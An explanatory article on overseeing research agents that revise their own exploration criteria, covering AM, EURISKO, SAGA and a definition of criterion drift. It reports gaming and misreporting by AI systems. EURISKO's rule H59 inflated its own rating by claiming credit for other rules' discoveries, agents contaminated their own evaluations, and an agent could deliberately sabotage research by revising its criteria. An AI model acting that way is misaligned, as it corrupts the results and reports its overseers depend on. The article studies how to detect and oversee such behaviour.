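# Oversight of automated research agents that revise their own exploration criteria

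## What guides a research agent's choice of what to test

A research agent is a computer program that proposes experiments, runs them and interprets the results with little human direction. Developers today usually build one around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and give it tools for writing and running code. Such agents work on mathematics, chemistry, software and, increasingly, AI itself. They can generate far more ideas for experiments than they can run, so each needs a way to rank the ideas. An agent's exploration criterion is whatever it uses to rank them, such as a formula, a set of rules or a model's judgment.

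Some agents revise their criteria for choosing what to test while they work. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO did so in the early 1980s, and language-model systems such as SAGA and the agent in *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) now do versions of this. Overseeing these agents is harder than checking their answers because the criteria they use to choose questions also change.

How much people still choose the research questions varies widely. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) describes automated assistants that carry out one stage of a study, such as a series of experiments, on a hypothesis supplied by a human, and "autonomous scientific partners" that form the hypotheses while a human sets broad directions and checks the results. The agent's choice of what to test matters most with autonomous partners, because no one else makes that choice.

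### The parts of a research agent

Most research agents have the same few parts, and the letters used here for several of them come from Ahmed and colleagues. A candidate, x, is anything the agent might submit as a result, such as a program or a design. The task evaluator, f, is the official test, which takes a finished candidate and returns a number f(x), where higher is better. The budget, B, caps the number of attempts (other systems cap hours or dollars). The history, H, holds every candidate so far, with its score and the earlier candidates it came from. When the run ends, the agent returns the candidate with the highest f(x) among its starting point x₀ and the n ≤ B candidates it has tried.

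The remaining parts are the exploration criterion, c, which ranks what to try next, and the search policy, which acts on that ranking. The policy determines which past result to build on, how to vary it and which results to keep in the working pool. In a typical round, the agent reads H, drafts several proposals, scores each with c, and develops the best-ranked one into a candidate x. The evaluator computes f(x). The agent then adds the outcome to H, subtracts one from B and starts again.

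Xin, Siow and colleagues (2026) tested the *EurekAgent* system on problems that included packing 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. That sum is f, and a separate program computes it. The agent can submit solutions to that program but cannot read or edit it. H is a ranked file of past solutions together with the version history of the code, and B is a limit on time and spending. In every round, one session of the language model reads the ranked solutions and writes a short list of hypotheses, and parallel sessions then develop one each. The language model's judgment of which hypotheses look promising serves as c, and nobody wrote a formula for it. For less than $11, the system reached a sum of 2.635999, compared with the previous AI record of 2.635986.

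Both f and c attach a value to an idea, but f applies to something that exists and c to something that doesn't exist yet. A mistake in f lets a bad result win, while a mistake in c means that a good experiment is never run, and H contains no trace of the loss. As long as f is sound and stays fixed, a poor c can waste the budget but cannot make a bad candidate score well.

How an agent allocates its search budget still makes a large difference. *Arbor* (2026) compares four search policies for optimising computer systems, using the same agent, tools and hardware, and finds that their outcomes differ. One measure is coverage, the fraction of the listed optimisation types that a policy tries at least once. Coverage and the share of changes a policy keeps together distinguish policies that explore widely but shallowly from those that concentrate on a few productive areas.

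The evaluator's score depends only on x, whereas c usually depends on H as well. Novelty, for example, is measured against what the agent has already tried, so the same proposal can rate 0.9 early in a run and 0.2 later under the same rule. A changed rating therefore doesn't by itself show that the agent has revised its criterion, because a revision is a change in the rule.

### Two proposals and a change of weights

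Suppose an agent rates each proposal from 0 to 1 on expected gain, novelty and cheapness, and ranks proposals by

c = 0.6 × gain + 0.3 × novelty + 0.1 × cheapness.

Proposal A refines the current best design, and Proposal B is an approach the agent has not tried. Partway through the run, the agent swaps the first two weights.

| | Gain | Novelty | Cheapness | c with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | c with weights 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 |
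|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Proposal B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

A's first score is 0.54 + 0.03 + 0.05, and the other scores are calculated the same way. The agent runs A before the swap and B after it. The task, including its evaluator, budget and two proposals, stays the same throughout.

A much smaller change than the swap would also put proposal B ahead. Moving 0.05 of weight from gain to novelty, which makes the weights 0.55 and 0.35, gives B a lead of 0.585 to 0.58. The effect compounds because B's result goes into H and later proposals build on it. After twenty rounds, the agent may be exploring a family of designs it would never have tried under the old weights.

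The numbers can't show whether the swap was a good idea. If the last thirty refinements of the current design brought no improvement, the swap was probably overdue. If the agent raised the weight on novelty only because novel proposals are easier to write, the swap was a mistake that might not show up in f until most of the budget is gone.

### Reasons to revise

Gain, novelty and cheapness in the example are measurable proxies for what one cares about, which is something like how much the experiment will advance the work. A first criterion is nearly always a proxy, and often a rough one. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tests which measures pick out the theorems that contributors to Mathlib, a large library of machine-checked mathematics, had listed as main results. The ratio of proof length to statement length, which some systems use as their measure of interest, ranked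 a listed theorem above an unlisted one from the same subfield in 68.5% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. A weighted sum of many features, the same form as the c above but with weights that Gangloff fitted to people's actual selections, did so in 78.3%, so an agent that started with the ratio alone would have good reason to change its criterion.

Proxies also tend to get worse once something optimises them. This is Goodhart's law, which *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) quotes in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The paper gives the example of an agent that maximises a novelty score by producing many superficially different but trivial solutions.

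A related term, reward hacking, is when a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing what the score was meant to reward. Xin and colleagues point to incidents in which research agents contaminated their own evaluations, which is why they keep their evaluator outside the agent's workspace. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule used to compare systems, can be exploited in the same way. SWE-bench, one of the benchmarks that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses, gives a model a real codebase and a bug report and counts the repair as correct if the project's tests pass. A patch that passes the tests usually fixes the bug, but it can still be wrong.

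A stalled search, like a poor starting proxy, can be a reason to revise the criterion. Ahmed and colleagues observe that a strategy with quick early gains often concentrates later effort on a narrow family of solutions. A criterion that relies heavily on expected gain will make this worse, because gain is easiest to predict for small variations on the current best solution. The obvious fix is to shift some weight from expected gain to novelty.

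The search sometimes reaches areas that no existing rules cover. One of Gangloff's features measures how widely a proof draws on different subfields, and that number has no settled meaning for a theorem in a subfield the agent has just invented. Lenat met this problem with AM, the program he wrote before EURISKO. Keeping the old criterion is not a cautious choice in such a case, because it was never designed to rank anything there.

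A blanket ban on agents revising their exploration criteria has drawbacks, which are greatest in long, open-ended searches, where people most want agents to do well on their own.

### Where criteria come from

The oldest way to get a criterion is for a person to write one. It can be a set of weights, as in the example, or a measure such as learning progress, which researchers use to choose training tasks for an agent. Zhang and colleagues describe a version that keeps a fast and a slow running average of the agent's success rate on each task and favours tasks where the two differ most. A large difference means that the agent is currently improving or forgetting. This method avoids tasks that are hopeless or already mastered, but a pointless skill can score as highly as a useful one. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that endlessly learns to lay out silverware in slightly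 new arrangements.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's curiosity rewards replace the list of features with a single principle. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) proposes that data interest an observer while the observer is learning to compress them better, that is, to describe them more briefly by finding a regularity. The reward is the improvement, or the steepness of the learning curve. Suppose the data are the string 010101 and so on for a million digits. At first an agent may store every digit. Once it finds the rule, the description shrinks to a few symbols and the agent earns a large reward, after which it has nothing left to gain. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) describes the agent as bored by what it can already compress. Random noise earns no reward either, however surprising each digit is, because no amount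 of learning shortens its description. The formula for c stays fixed, but the ranking it produces changes as the agent learns.

The weakness of compression progress is that it depends on the learner and doesn't account for what people value. *OMNI* tries to address this by having a language model judge which tasks are interesting, on the theory that a model trained on huge amounts of human writing has learned what humans find interesting or dull. Zhang and colleagues gave the model a list of tasks the agent already did well and had it predict which others would be interesting to learn next. They still based each task's sampling weight on learning progress, but multiplied the weight of every "boring" task by 0.001, which nearly eliminates those tasks from sampling.

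They tested this in several settings, including Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks hidden among 90 boring ones and 1,023 extremely hard ones. The agent learned better than it did with learning progress alone. But the boring tasks were numerical repeats, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three. Spotting those is a fairly easy form of taste, so the result is weaker evidence of whether a language model can tell a promising research direction from a fashionable one. The follow-up, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), extends the idea to tasks that a model invents, and compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive before judging whether it is interestingly new.

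Gangloff's study used a harder test, comparing against the choices of working mathematicians. A language-model judge that saw only the statement of a theorem picked out main results in 75.9% of pairs, slightly below the weighted features, and the two together reached 81.3%. The judge was a mid-sized model from 2024, so its score probably understates what current models can do. The more useful finding is that the combination beat either one alone, which suggests that judgment and explicit measures catch partly different things and that an agent relying on only one is leaving information out.

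The choice also affects how visible a revision is. A numerical change, such as from 0.6 to 0.3, is easy to read. When c is a model's judgment, a revision may be a reworded instruction, and its effect on the ranking is hard to predict without trying it.

### How much research agents now decide

For most of the history of AI, these questions applied only to laboratory curiosities. That has changed at Anthropic, whose *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated in September 2026 that the company's model, Claude, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from 1% in March. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and "led" does not mean "worked alone". According to a Reuters story on KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, none of the measured work was fully autonomous, though about 30,000 agents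 were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, has checked the general picture, though not the 26%. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

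Neither figure isolates the choice of what to test. Anthropic's essay from June 2026 comes closer. It defines research as deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next, and reports that Claude still lagged well behind skilled people in choosing goals. The gap was closing on smaller choices. Anthropic collected 129 moments in which one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, compare Claude's next step with the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The test favours Claude because the human went wrong in every case, so the percentages themselves mean little, but the rise between them is harder to dismiss.

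Some of this work is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend and to test whether they do. Anthropic found that in one week in July, safety research used about 6% of the computing power for AI research overall, and 12% of the part that AI itself carried out. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents designed every experiment on an open safety problem themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the agents had an f. Nobody has an f for many alignment questions. For example, no test gives a trustworthy measure of whether a model would behave the same way if it were sure that no one was checking. An agent working on such a question has to use its own criterion, c, partly to evaluate results, so a change in c can affect which findings it reports as well as which experiments it runs.

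## AM and EURISKO, early programs that judged and rewrote their own rules

Douglas Lenat wrote AM for his doctorate at Stanford in the mid-1970s. The program explored elementary mathematics and had no task evaluator, because nobody had a formula for scoring a new concept. It therefore used its own rules both to choose what to try and to judge the results. Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also rewrite its rules as it ran. He published the programs' failures as well as their successes, which makes them a useful early case of criterion revision, although nearly all the evidence comes from him.

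### How AM chose its next task

AM began with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as union and equality. As Lenat (1976) explains in *AM*, each concept was a data structure with about 25 slots for properties such as its definition, examples and worth. Most slots were empty at the start. AM only chose slots and tried to fill them, which sometimes produced new concepts with empty slots of their own.

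AM chose its tasks from an agenda, which listed each task, such as finding examples of prime numbers, with the reasons for doing it. It repeatedly carried out the task with the best supporting reasons. If-then rules of thumb, which Lenat calls heuristics, proposed the tasks, filled the slots, defined new concepts and estimated how interesting each concept was. The thesis gives their number as 250, and Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) gives it as 243. *Heuristics* (1979), an appendix to his account of AM, lists 242, but some entries stand for several rules in the code, so the exact count doesn't mean much.

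One heuristic has AM study the members of a set A that a function maps to the extremes of an ordered set B. For example, a function can map each number to its set of divisors, with those sets ordered by size. Apart from 1, the numbers with the fewest divisors are the primes, which have two each. AM had reached divisors through another heuristic, which has it study the inverse of any interesting function, in this case multiplication.

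AM's exploration criterion was its set of rules for rating interest. Under the rules described in *Heuristics*, a concept is boring if several attempts to find examples turn up only a couple. It becomes more interesting if AM derives it again by a different route, or if all its examples happen to satisfy a condition that few other things satisfy. Interest also spreads between related concepts, so divisors became more interesting because they were closely related to multiplication. An object is also interesting if it has none of the interesting features that nearly every other example of its concept has.

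AM also used its ratings to allocate memory. It limited how much each slot of a concept could hold by multiplying the concept's worth by the general worth of that type of slot, so low-rated concepts got less space as well as less attention. When a slot exceeded its limit, AM deleted entries at random, with those near the end of the list more likely to be deleted.

### Why AM ran out of good ideas

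AM started from sets and arrived at natural numbers, multiplication and primes, and it conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorisation. These results were striking for a program that began without the concept of a number, though Lenat is clear that AM on its own found no mathematics that was new to the world.

The journalist George Johnson interviewed Lenat and reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that after about 200 discoveries, AM began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts, which Lenat called the hit rate, fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

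Lenat thought the problem was that AM's heuristics suited sets, but AM had moved on to number theory and couldn't find the rules of thumb it needed there. He tested this by adding some new heuristics himself, and according to Johnson the hit rate rose slightly. That is rather weak support, because if missing heuristics were the whole problem, a few good ones should have raised the hit rate more, unless the ones he added weren't very good.

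Lenat nevertheless built the diagnosis into a general model of research in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983). In the first four steps, which AM already carried out, the program gathers data about new concepts, looks for regularities, forms and tests hypotheses, and makes definitions that let it state the useful ones more briefly. After AM, Lenat added a fifth step, in which the program derives new heuristics from hindsight, and a sixth, in which it occasionally changes how it represents the field. On this view, a program that can't revise its own rules will stall in any field it opens up, however good its original rules were.

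### EURISKO's rules as concepts

In EURISKO, a heuristic rule is a concept like any other, with slots that the program can read and change. A rule for improving concepts can therefore be applied to rules, including itself. Lenat saw no need for a separate class of rules about rules, but EURISKO eventually defined one anyway, mainly for what he calls aesthetic reasons. It kept the class because it then found that a rule usually takes much longer to run on other rules than on ordinary concepts. Such runs are slow because testing a new rule may mean using it to create and test a dozen new concepts.

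Every concept has a Worth between 0 and 1000, and some have a second rating, MyWorth, which measures how useful the entry has been to the program's research. Lenat gives the example of the energy gun, a weapon in a war game that EURISKO played. Its Worth, the gun's value on a ship, fell from 500 to 100 after simulated battles in which enough armour stopped it completely. Its MyWorth fell from 500 to 400 because EURISKO had spent time looking for analogies between the gun and other weapons and found little. MyWorth is closer to an exploration criterion, since it bears on where to spend effort next.

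The program ran a loop of selecting, executing and then holding a post-mortem, at three levels:

- At the top level it picked a topic, such as games or number theory, and stayed with it for minutes or, rarely, days of computing time.
- Within the topic it picked a task. It first re-evaluated the reasons for the task at the top of the agenda, because reasons go stale, and put the task back if its rating had dropped below the next one's.
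- Within the task it picked heuristics and ran them until they had nothing more to offer or the time and memory ran out.

The post-mortem of a task covered how many rules had succeeded, what resources the task had used and whether it deserved another try. A failed task usually went back on the agenda with new tasks that might make it possible. EURISKO also stored data about its rules' past performance in record-keeping slots, which are discussed further under the recording of criterion changes.

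Lenat's first attempts to let heuristics modify heuristics, from 1976 on, failed "time after time". Each rule had one IF part and one THEN part, and either could be more than a page of Lisp code. A random change to a page of code nearly always breaks it. Over six years he split the two parts into dozens of specialised slots, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Small changes then often produced a rule that made sense.

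A heuristic labelled H12 had succeeded many times, and another rule recommends generalising anything with such a record, so EURISKO added a task to generalise H12 to its agenda. Each heuristic has a quick test for whether it might be relevant and a slower one for whether it is. H12's quick test joined its conditions with AND, and EURISKO made a variant, H12′, that joined them with OR. If the original test had required a concept to be an operation and to have known examples, for instance, the new test would also pass concepts that had known examples but were not operations.

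H12′ passed its quick test much more often than H12, but it was truly relevant no more often, and the test took about as long as before. EURISKO detected this and deleted H12′. It then wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One forbade replacing AND with OR in an IF slot, another forbade generalising the quick test at all, and a third forbade changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these were obviously too broad, so EURISKO gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how it performed. The first rule and a variant of the second survived permanently.

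This is among the best published examples of criterion revision. The change had a definite purpose, the program could measure whether the change achieved it, and the program treated its own lesson as provisional. But it measured only how often a rule applied and how long the rule's test took, neither of which depends on anyone's opinion of what is interesting.

EURISKO's results were less impressive in mathematics, the field that had prompted the project. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and kept 200 as interesting, a judgment that human inspection later confirmed. Among these, Lenat counts 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 new kinds of slot. But he also writes that EURISKO devised no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had lacked.

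### Rules that raised their own ratings

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but at first they couldn't see why it rated so highly. They monitored it and found that whenever any part of the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

EURISKO generated variants of rules and favoured those with a high Worth, a rating that depended partly on a rule's discoveries. A rule could therefore gain Worth by making good discoveries or, far more easily, by adding its name to other rules' discoveries. The program selected for both, so this could happen without any rule having anything like a motive. H59 is an early case of reward hacking, except that the number it inflated was part of the exploration criterion. There was no separate score for finished results that might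 have exposed the problem, and Lenat found it by watching the rule run.

Preventing a repeat was hard because, as Lenat explains, the rules had full access to EURISKO's code and so to any safeguard he might put there. If he had added a rule that removed false names from the list of discoverers, it would have been one more concept with slots and a Worth, and any other rule could have edited or deleted it. A second safeguard to protect the first would have had the same weakness. Lenat settled on a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. He describes it in one sentence and doesn't list what it contained, but it is recognisably a forerunner of the protected cores in today's research agents.

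Another heuristic, which arose during what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. It was machine-made itself, and EURISKO happened to choose it as one of the first to delete, which ended the problem. If EURISKO had chosen it last, the rule could have removed everything the program had learned about making rules, including what it had learned from H12.

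Other kinds of self-modification did more obvious damage. Lenat wrote the program's control loop in a form that EURISKO could edit, and he reports that its attempts to edit it always led to bugs. EURISKO also experimented with Lisp functions, including EQUAL, which tests whether two structures match, and EQ, a faster test of whether they are the same object. One heuristic suggested adding an EQ test to the front of EQUAL. To Lenat's surprise, this made EQUAL faster, because of a small fault in the Lisp system. EURISKO also replaced EQUAL with EQ in various places in its own code, and most of those replacements were wrong. In related experiments, it became able to corrupt the basic data on which it ran.

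### Winning a war game

EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules fill more than a hundred pages. A ship has about 50 parameters and a fleet can have up to 100 ships, so no program could search all the designs. Lenat entered the US national tournament in 1981 with a fleet that EURISKO had helped design, and won. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

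Douglas Lenat typed 146 concepts from the game Traveller into EURISKO by hand and gave it a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships. The program varied the fleet and simulated battles. After each battle it isolated the differences between winner and loser and drafted several general rules, any of which would have favoured the winner. It checked these against recorded battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and had them fight. Unlike in most of its mathematics, EURISKO had something close to a task evaluator, because a fleet either won its battle or lost it. No rule in the program could alter the final test, which was the tournament.

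EURISKO's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost 15 ships and the enemy lost 5 in the first exchange of fire, but after four exchanges EURISKO had 46 ships left and the enemy had 1. Several opponents resigned early. The result went against the expert opinion of the game's designers, whose mathematical model had favoured about 20 giant ships. It was perhaps less of a departure than it seems, because the second-placed fleet was a less extreme version of EURISKO's design.

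Lenat acknowledges that EURISKO had found loopholes in the game, and that little of what it found might apply to real naval design. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduces its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. It also included a tiny, agile ship that ordinary weapons couldn't hit. If the battle went badly, that ship could hold the line while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle could start again.

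Whether exploiting the loopholes was a failure depends on the program's purpose. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, and the rules allowed the loopholes. A navy that had used the same program to plan real ships would have received very bad advice, even though the designs performed extremely well in simulation.

The 1982 win is better evidence of the value of revised rules. According to Johnson, the organisers announced the final tournament rules only about a week beforehand, too late to start the search from nothing. Many of the old designs had become illegal or useless, but most of the general heuristics still held. One favoured nearly extreme solutions, such as a fleet of 96 ships when the limit is 100. EURISKO used it to quickly design a ship with almost no defence, which filled an important role in the new fleet. After the win, the organisers asked Lenat not to come back.

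It is hard to say how much of this was EURISKO's own doing. By the time of the paper, the program had run for 1,300 hours on the fleets, and Lenat had gone through the results after every 12 hours or so of running time, which makes roughly a hundred rounds of human selection. He deleted heuristics that he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he "understood and liked". He divides the credit for the win about 60/40 between himself and EURISKO and adds that neither could have won alone. The program supplied the innovative designs, and he caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of its time.

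The 60/40 split is only an impression, because nobody ran the program without the culling to compare the results. The tournaments are evidence that a self-revising program can do well when a person reviews its rules about every 12 hours of running time and the final test is a real contest, but they are little evidence of how EURISKO would do on its own.

### The dispute over why AM worked

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna (1984) objected to the way Lenat had presented AM. In *AM*, a case study in research methods, they argue that much work in artificial intelligence consists of large, impressive-looking programs whose theoretical content is unclear. They use AM as their example because its techniques remained "somewhat obscure" despite its performance. This obscurity is a problem for oversight as well as for science, because outsiders who don't know which parts of a program produced a result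 can't predict what changing those parts will do.

A reply appeared directly after their article in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence*. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, focuses on how a concept's form relates to its content. Lenat had already made the argument in his EURISKO paper. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program that tests whether something is an example of it. The test for a set of sets checks that an object is a set and that each of its members is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a working test for a list of lists, which is a sensible new concept. Lisp has deep roots in mathematics, so small changes to short Lisp programs often produce meaningful mathematics.

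On this account, AM was searching a space of small Lisp programs that happened to contain a lot of good mathematics, and Lenat concedes that this makes its success look "much more like a fluke". The account also explains why AM stalled. As it built new concepts on old ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to them no longer gave sensible results. Heuristics had the same problem from the start, which is why EURISKO needed so many slots to represent them.

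Kenneth Haase, then at MIT, tested parts of this by building a successor called Cyrano. An early prototype, which followed EURISKO's design closely, reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1986) calls the Lisp explanation correct but incomplete. Haase calculates that multiplication was only one step from AM's starting point and finding divisors only five, so even a blind search would have reached them eventually. The hard part was reaching concepts, such as number and prime, that made the later discoveries stand out as interesting.

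He puts much of the blame for the stall on rules whose outputs they couldn't use as inputs. His main example is AM's CANONIZE rule, which produced numbers. AM had two relations on lists, being equal and having the same size. CANONIZE looks for a function g such that

x and y have the same size exactly when g(x) = g(y).

The function AM found replaces every element with the symbol T, so the lists (a, b, c) and (p, q, r) both become (T, T, T). Lists of T's behave like counting numbers, and Lenat named them "Numbers". But CANONIZE could recognise only a handful of simple changes to lists, such as reordering or deleting elements, and a list of identical T's has little structure left to work with, so the rule's own result made it obsolete. Haase (1987) points out in a second paper, *Discovery Systems*, that AM used the rule exactly once.

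The two explanations suggest different fixes. If the language fits the subject poorly, the program needs a better vocabulary. If its rules can't work with their own results, it needs a different way of forming concepts. Cyrano's design follows the second approach and is meant to ensure that each round's results can be used in the next. Haase still expects the program to revise its own heuristics, because any fixed search will get worse as the vocabulary grows. The full version of Cyrano was unfinished in both papers, so they don't settle which explanation matters more.

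### How far to trust the record

Nearly every detail about what happened inside AM and EURISKO comes from Lenat. The tournaments were public and opponents had every reason to object, so they confirm the fleets, but not the process that produced them. Johnson's article draws on interviews with Lenat, so it does not independently confirm the 1983 paper. Johnson also describes the cheating rule a little differently, saying that it searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its own name in their creator slots.

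The programs also seem to have had more human help than a quick reading would suggest. AM could work backwards from some definitions to a procedure for generating examples, but only with special rules. When it needed to do this for a definition those rules didn't cover, Lenat "simply supplied whatever rules would be required", according to *Heuristics*. Naming a concept "Numbers" was another kind of help, because human readers take the name as a sign that the program has found something important. This help makes it hard to say what the programs could do unaided, though none of it is dishonest and Lenat reports it himself.

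The reported failures are probably more trustworthy than the reported successes. Lenat had little to gain from inventing H59 or the rule that deleted itself, and both are plausible results of a design in which rules can edit anything. Haase's partial reconstruction and the hours he spent with EURISKO at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto also lend some support to Lenat's account, but his prototype reproduced AM's results and not EURISKO's odder behaviour.

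Few other researchers followed up on AM. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called it a success in its behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had done the studies needed to explain it. That seems a bit hard on Lenat and Haase, who did try, but *Learning from am* (Ritchie, 1991) also notes that little later work built on AM and that its performance was difficult to replicate.

For decades one obstacle was the missing source code. Lenat said he hadn't kept a copy of either program. In November 2023, a few months after his death, a programmer searched for file names mentioned in the thesis and found both programs in a public archive of Stanford's old computer files. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the files were password-protected during Lenat's lifetime. The AM files are now online as *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa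 1977*, and Stanford's library holds a printout, *AM coding in Interlisp* (1975).

EURISKO runs again. White_Flame reports that another programmer, seveno4, got it working "with almost no changes" in Medley, a current version of the Lisp system that Lenat used, and seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for running it. Neither reports a run that recreates H59, the H12 episode or the winning fleets. The surviving version may not be the one that won, because the fleet work ran on Xerox machines and the recovered files come from Lenat's Stanford account. The archive does include files for the war game, however, and someone could now run EURISKO for a few hundred hours without Lenat's culling and see which rules rank highest.

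## When a revision counts as drift

Criterion drift is a revision that makes an agent's choices serve the purpose it was given less well. To make this exact, suppose an agent has a history H and some budget left, and is about to replace its criterion c with a new one, c′. Let V(c) be how well the rest of the run would serve the purpose if the agent kept c, averaged over chance events such as noisy experiments. V(c′) is the same quantity for the new criterion. The revision is drift if

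V(c′) < V(c).

Both quantities start from the same point in the run, so early successes that can't be repeated under the old criterion don't count in its favor. Because V averages over chance, a sensible revision followed by bad luck isn't drift. But V doesn't depend on what the agent believes, so an agent that sincerely but wrongly expects c′ to do better has still drifted.

V is usually impossible to measure directly, and the definition only clarifies what people disagree about when they dispute a revision. There is no standard alternative. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls it an open challenge to distinguish acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities after new intelligence, from acting on a misreading of the commander's intent.

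### Drift and its neighbours

Reward hacking and drift can occur separately. An agent can exploit a faulty test without changing how it chooses experiments, or drift without exploiting anything. The two overlap when part of a criterion inflates its own rating, as EURISKO's rule H59 did.

Goal drift is a change in what the agent is working towards. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of an agent debugging a login system. The agent is still on task if it also updates a related security library, but it has drifted if it moves on to speeding up unrelated database queries. Criterion drift can happen while the goal stays the same. For example, the agent may still be trying to fix the login bug but have become worse at ranking the possible causes.

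Studies of goal drift can therefore miss criterion drift. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build browser games from scratch, in runs that averaged about 1,000 model calls. A language model judged that 96% to 100% of sampled operations still served the task. The agent built on the model Kimi K3 scored 96.1%, but players rarely preferred its games. It spent 63.5% of its debugging on checks that never displayed a frame of the game, while the agents that players preferred mostly tested the whole game. Nothing suggests that the Kimi K3 agent revised its criterion, but an agent that drifted towards such checks would also have appeared to be on task.

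An agent can also narrow its search too early when its criterion never changes. *SwarmResearch* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) reports that long-running coding agents tend to settle on one broad approach and then spend hours on small edits. It attributes this to the agent's growing record of refinements to that approach and to the practice of keeping only one version of the program. In the paper's system, a coordinating agent launches search agents that each work on a separate copy of the program, many with no memory of earlier attempts.

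Even this coordinator was nearly greedy by default. It opened several approaches, moved its search agents to the top few and eventually put them all on the best one. Detailed instructions reduced this narrowing, but the coordinator still struggled to assign different problems to different agents. SwarmResearch matched or beat two competing systems on 13 of 15 tasks, with one run per task. On one of the other two, a box-stacking task, a competitor won by refining a strong approach, so narrowing isn't always a mistake.

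People change their criteria honestly too. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), participants needed criteria to grade a language model's outputs, but had to grade outputs to work out those criteria. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output. Two who had wanted every entity in a response to be a proper noun decided that most was enough. The paper calls this "criteria drift", without implying that it is an error. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks how much of it is a real change of standards and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs people saw. Adding a criterion for a newly discovered fault is probably learning, but lowering a standard to what the model can manage is more suspicious. Even an honest revision counts as drift if it makes later choices worse.

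Sabotage, by contrast, depends on intent. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deliberate sabotage by an agent with a hidden objective from systematic errors that nobody notices. Most drift would belong with the errors. But a saboteur could also revise its criterion to steer research away from a finding, which would meet the definition of drift. This would be harder to catch than drift caused by error, because the saboteur could invent a good reason for the change.

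### Three hard cases

An agent may replace the proxy a user named with a better one. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, which was built to do this. It alternates between optimising candidates for a set of objectives and revising those objectives. In an antibiotic design task, a version with fixed objectives optimised predicted potency so heavily that its molecules looked much less like usable drugs. The full version of SAGA added objectives for metabolic stability and drug-likeness.

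This revision isn't drift if the user wanted a drug, but it would be if the user was studying the potency predictor and wanted the molecules it rated highest. The laboratory results are encouraging but limited. Four of the 28 compounds the team made and tested blocked more than 80% of bacterial growth, with the help of a substance that weakens the bacteria's outer membrane, and only one of the four had minimal toxicity to human cells. All 28 were SAGA's own designs, so the tests don't show how compounds designed for the original objectives would have performed.

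*Agent Security Needs Redefinition* defines task drift as an unauthorised shift in the agent's governing objective, which might lead to a different judgement of the case. An agent can improve its criterion without permission or make it worse with permission, so an overseer needs to ask both whether a revision helped and whether the agent was entitled to make it.

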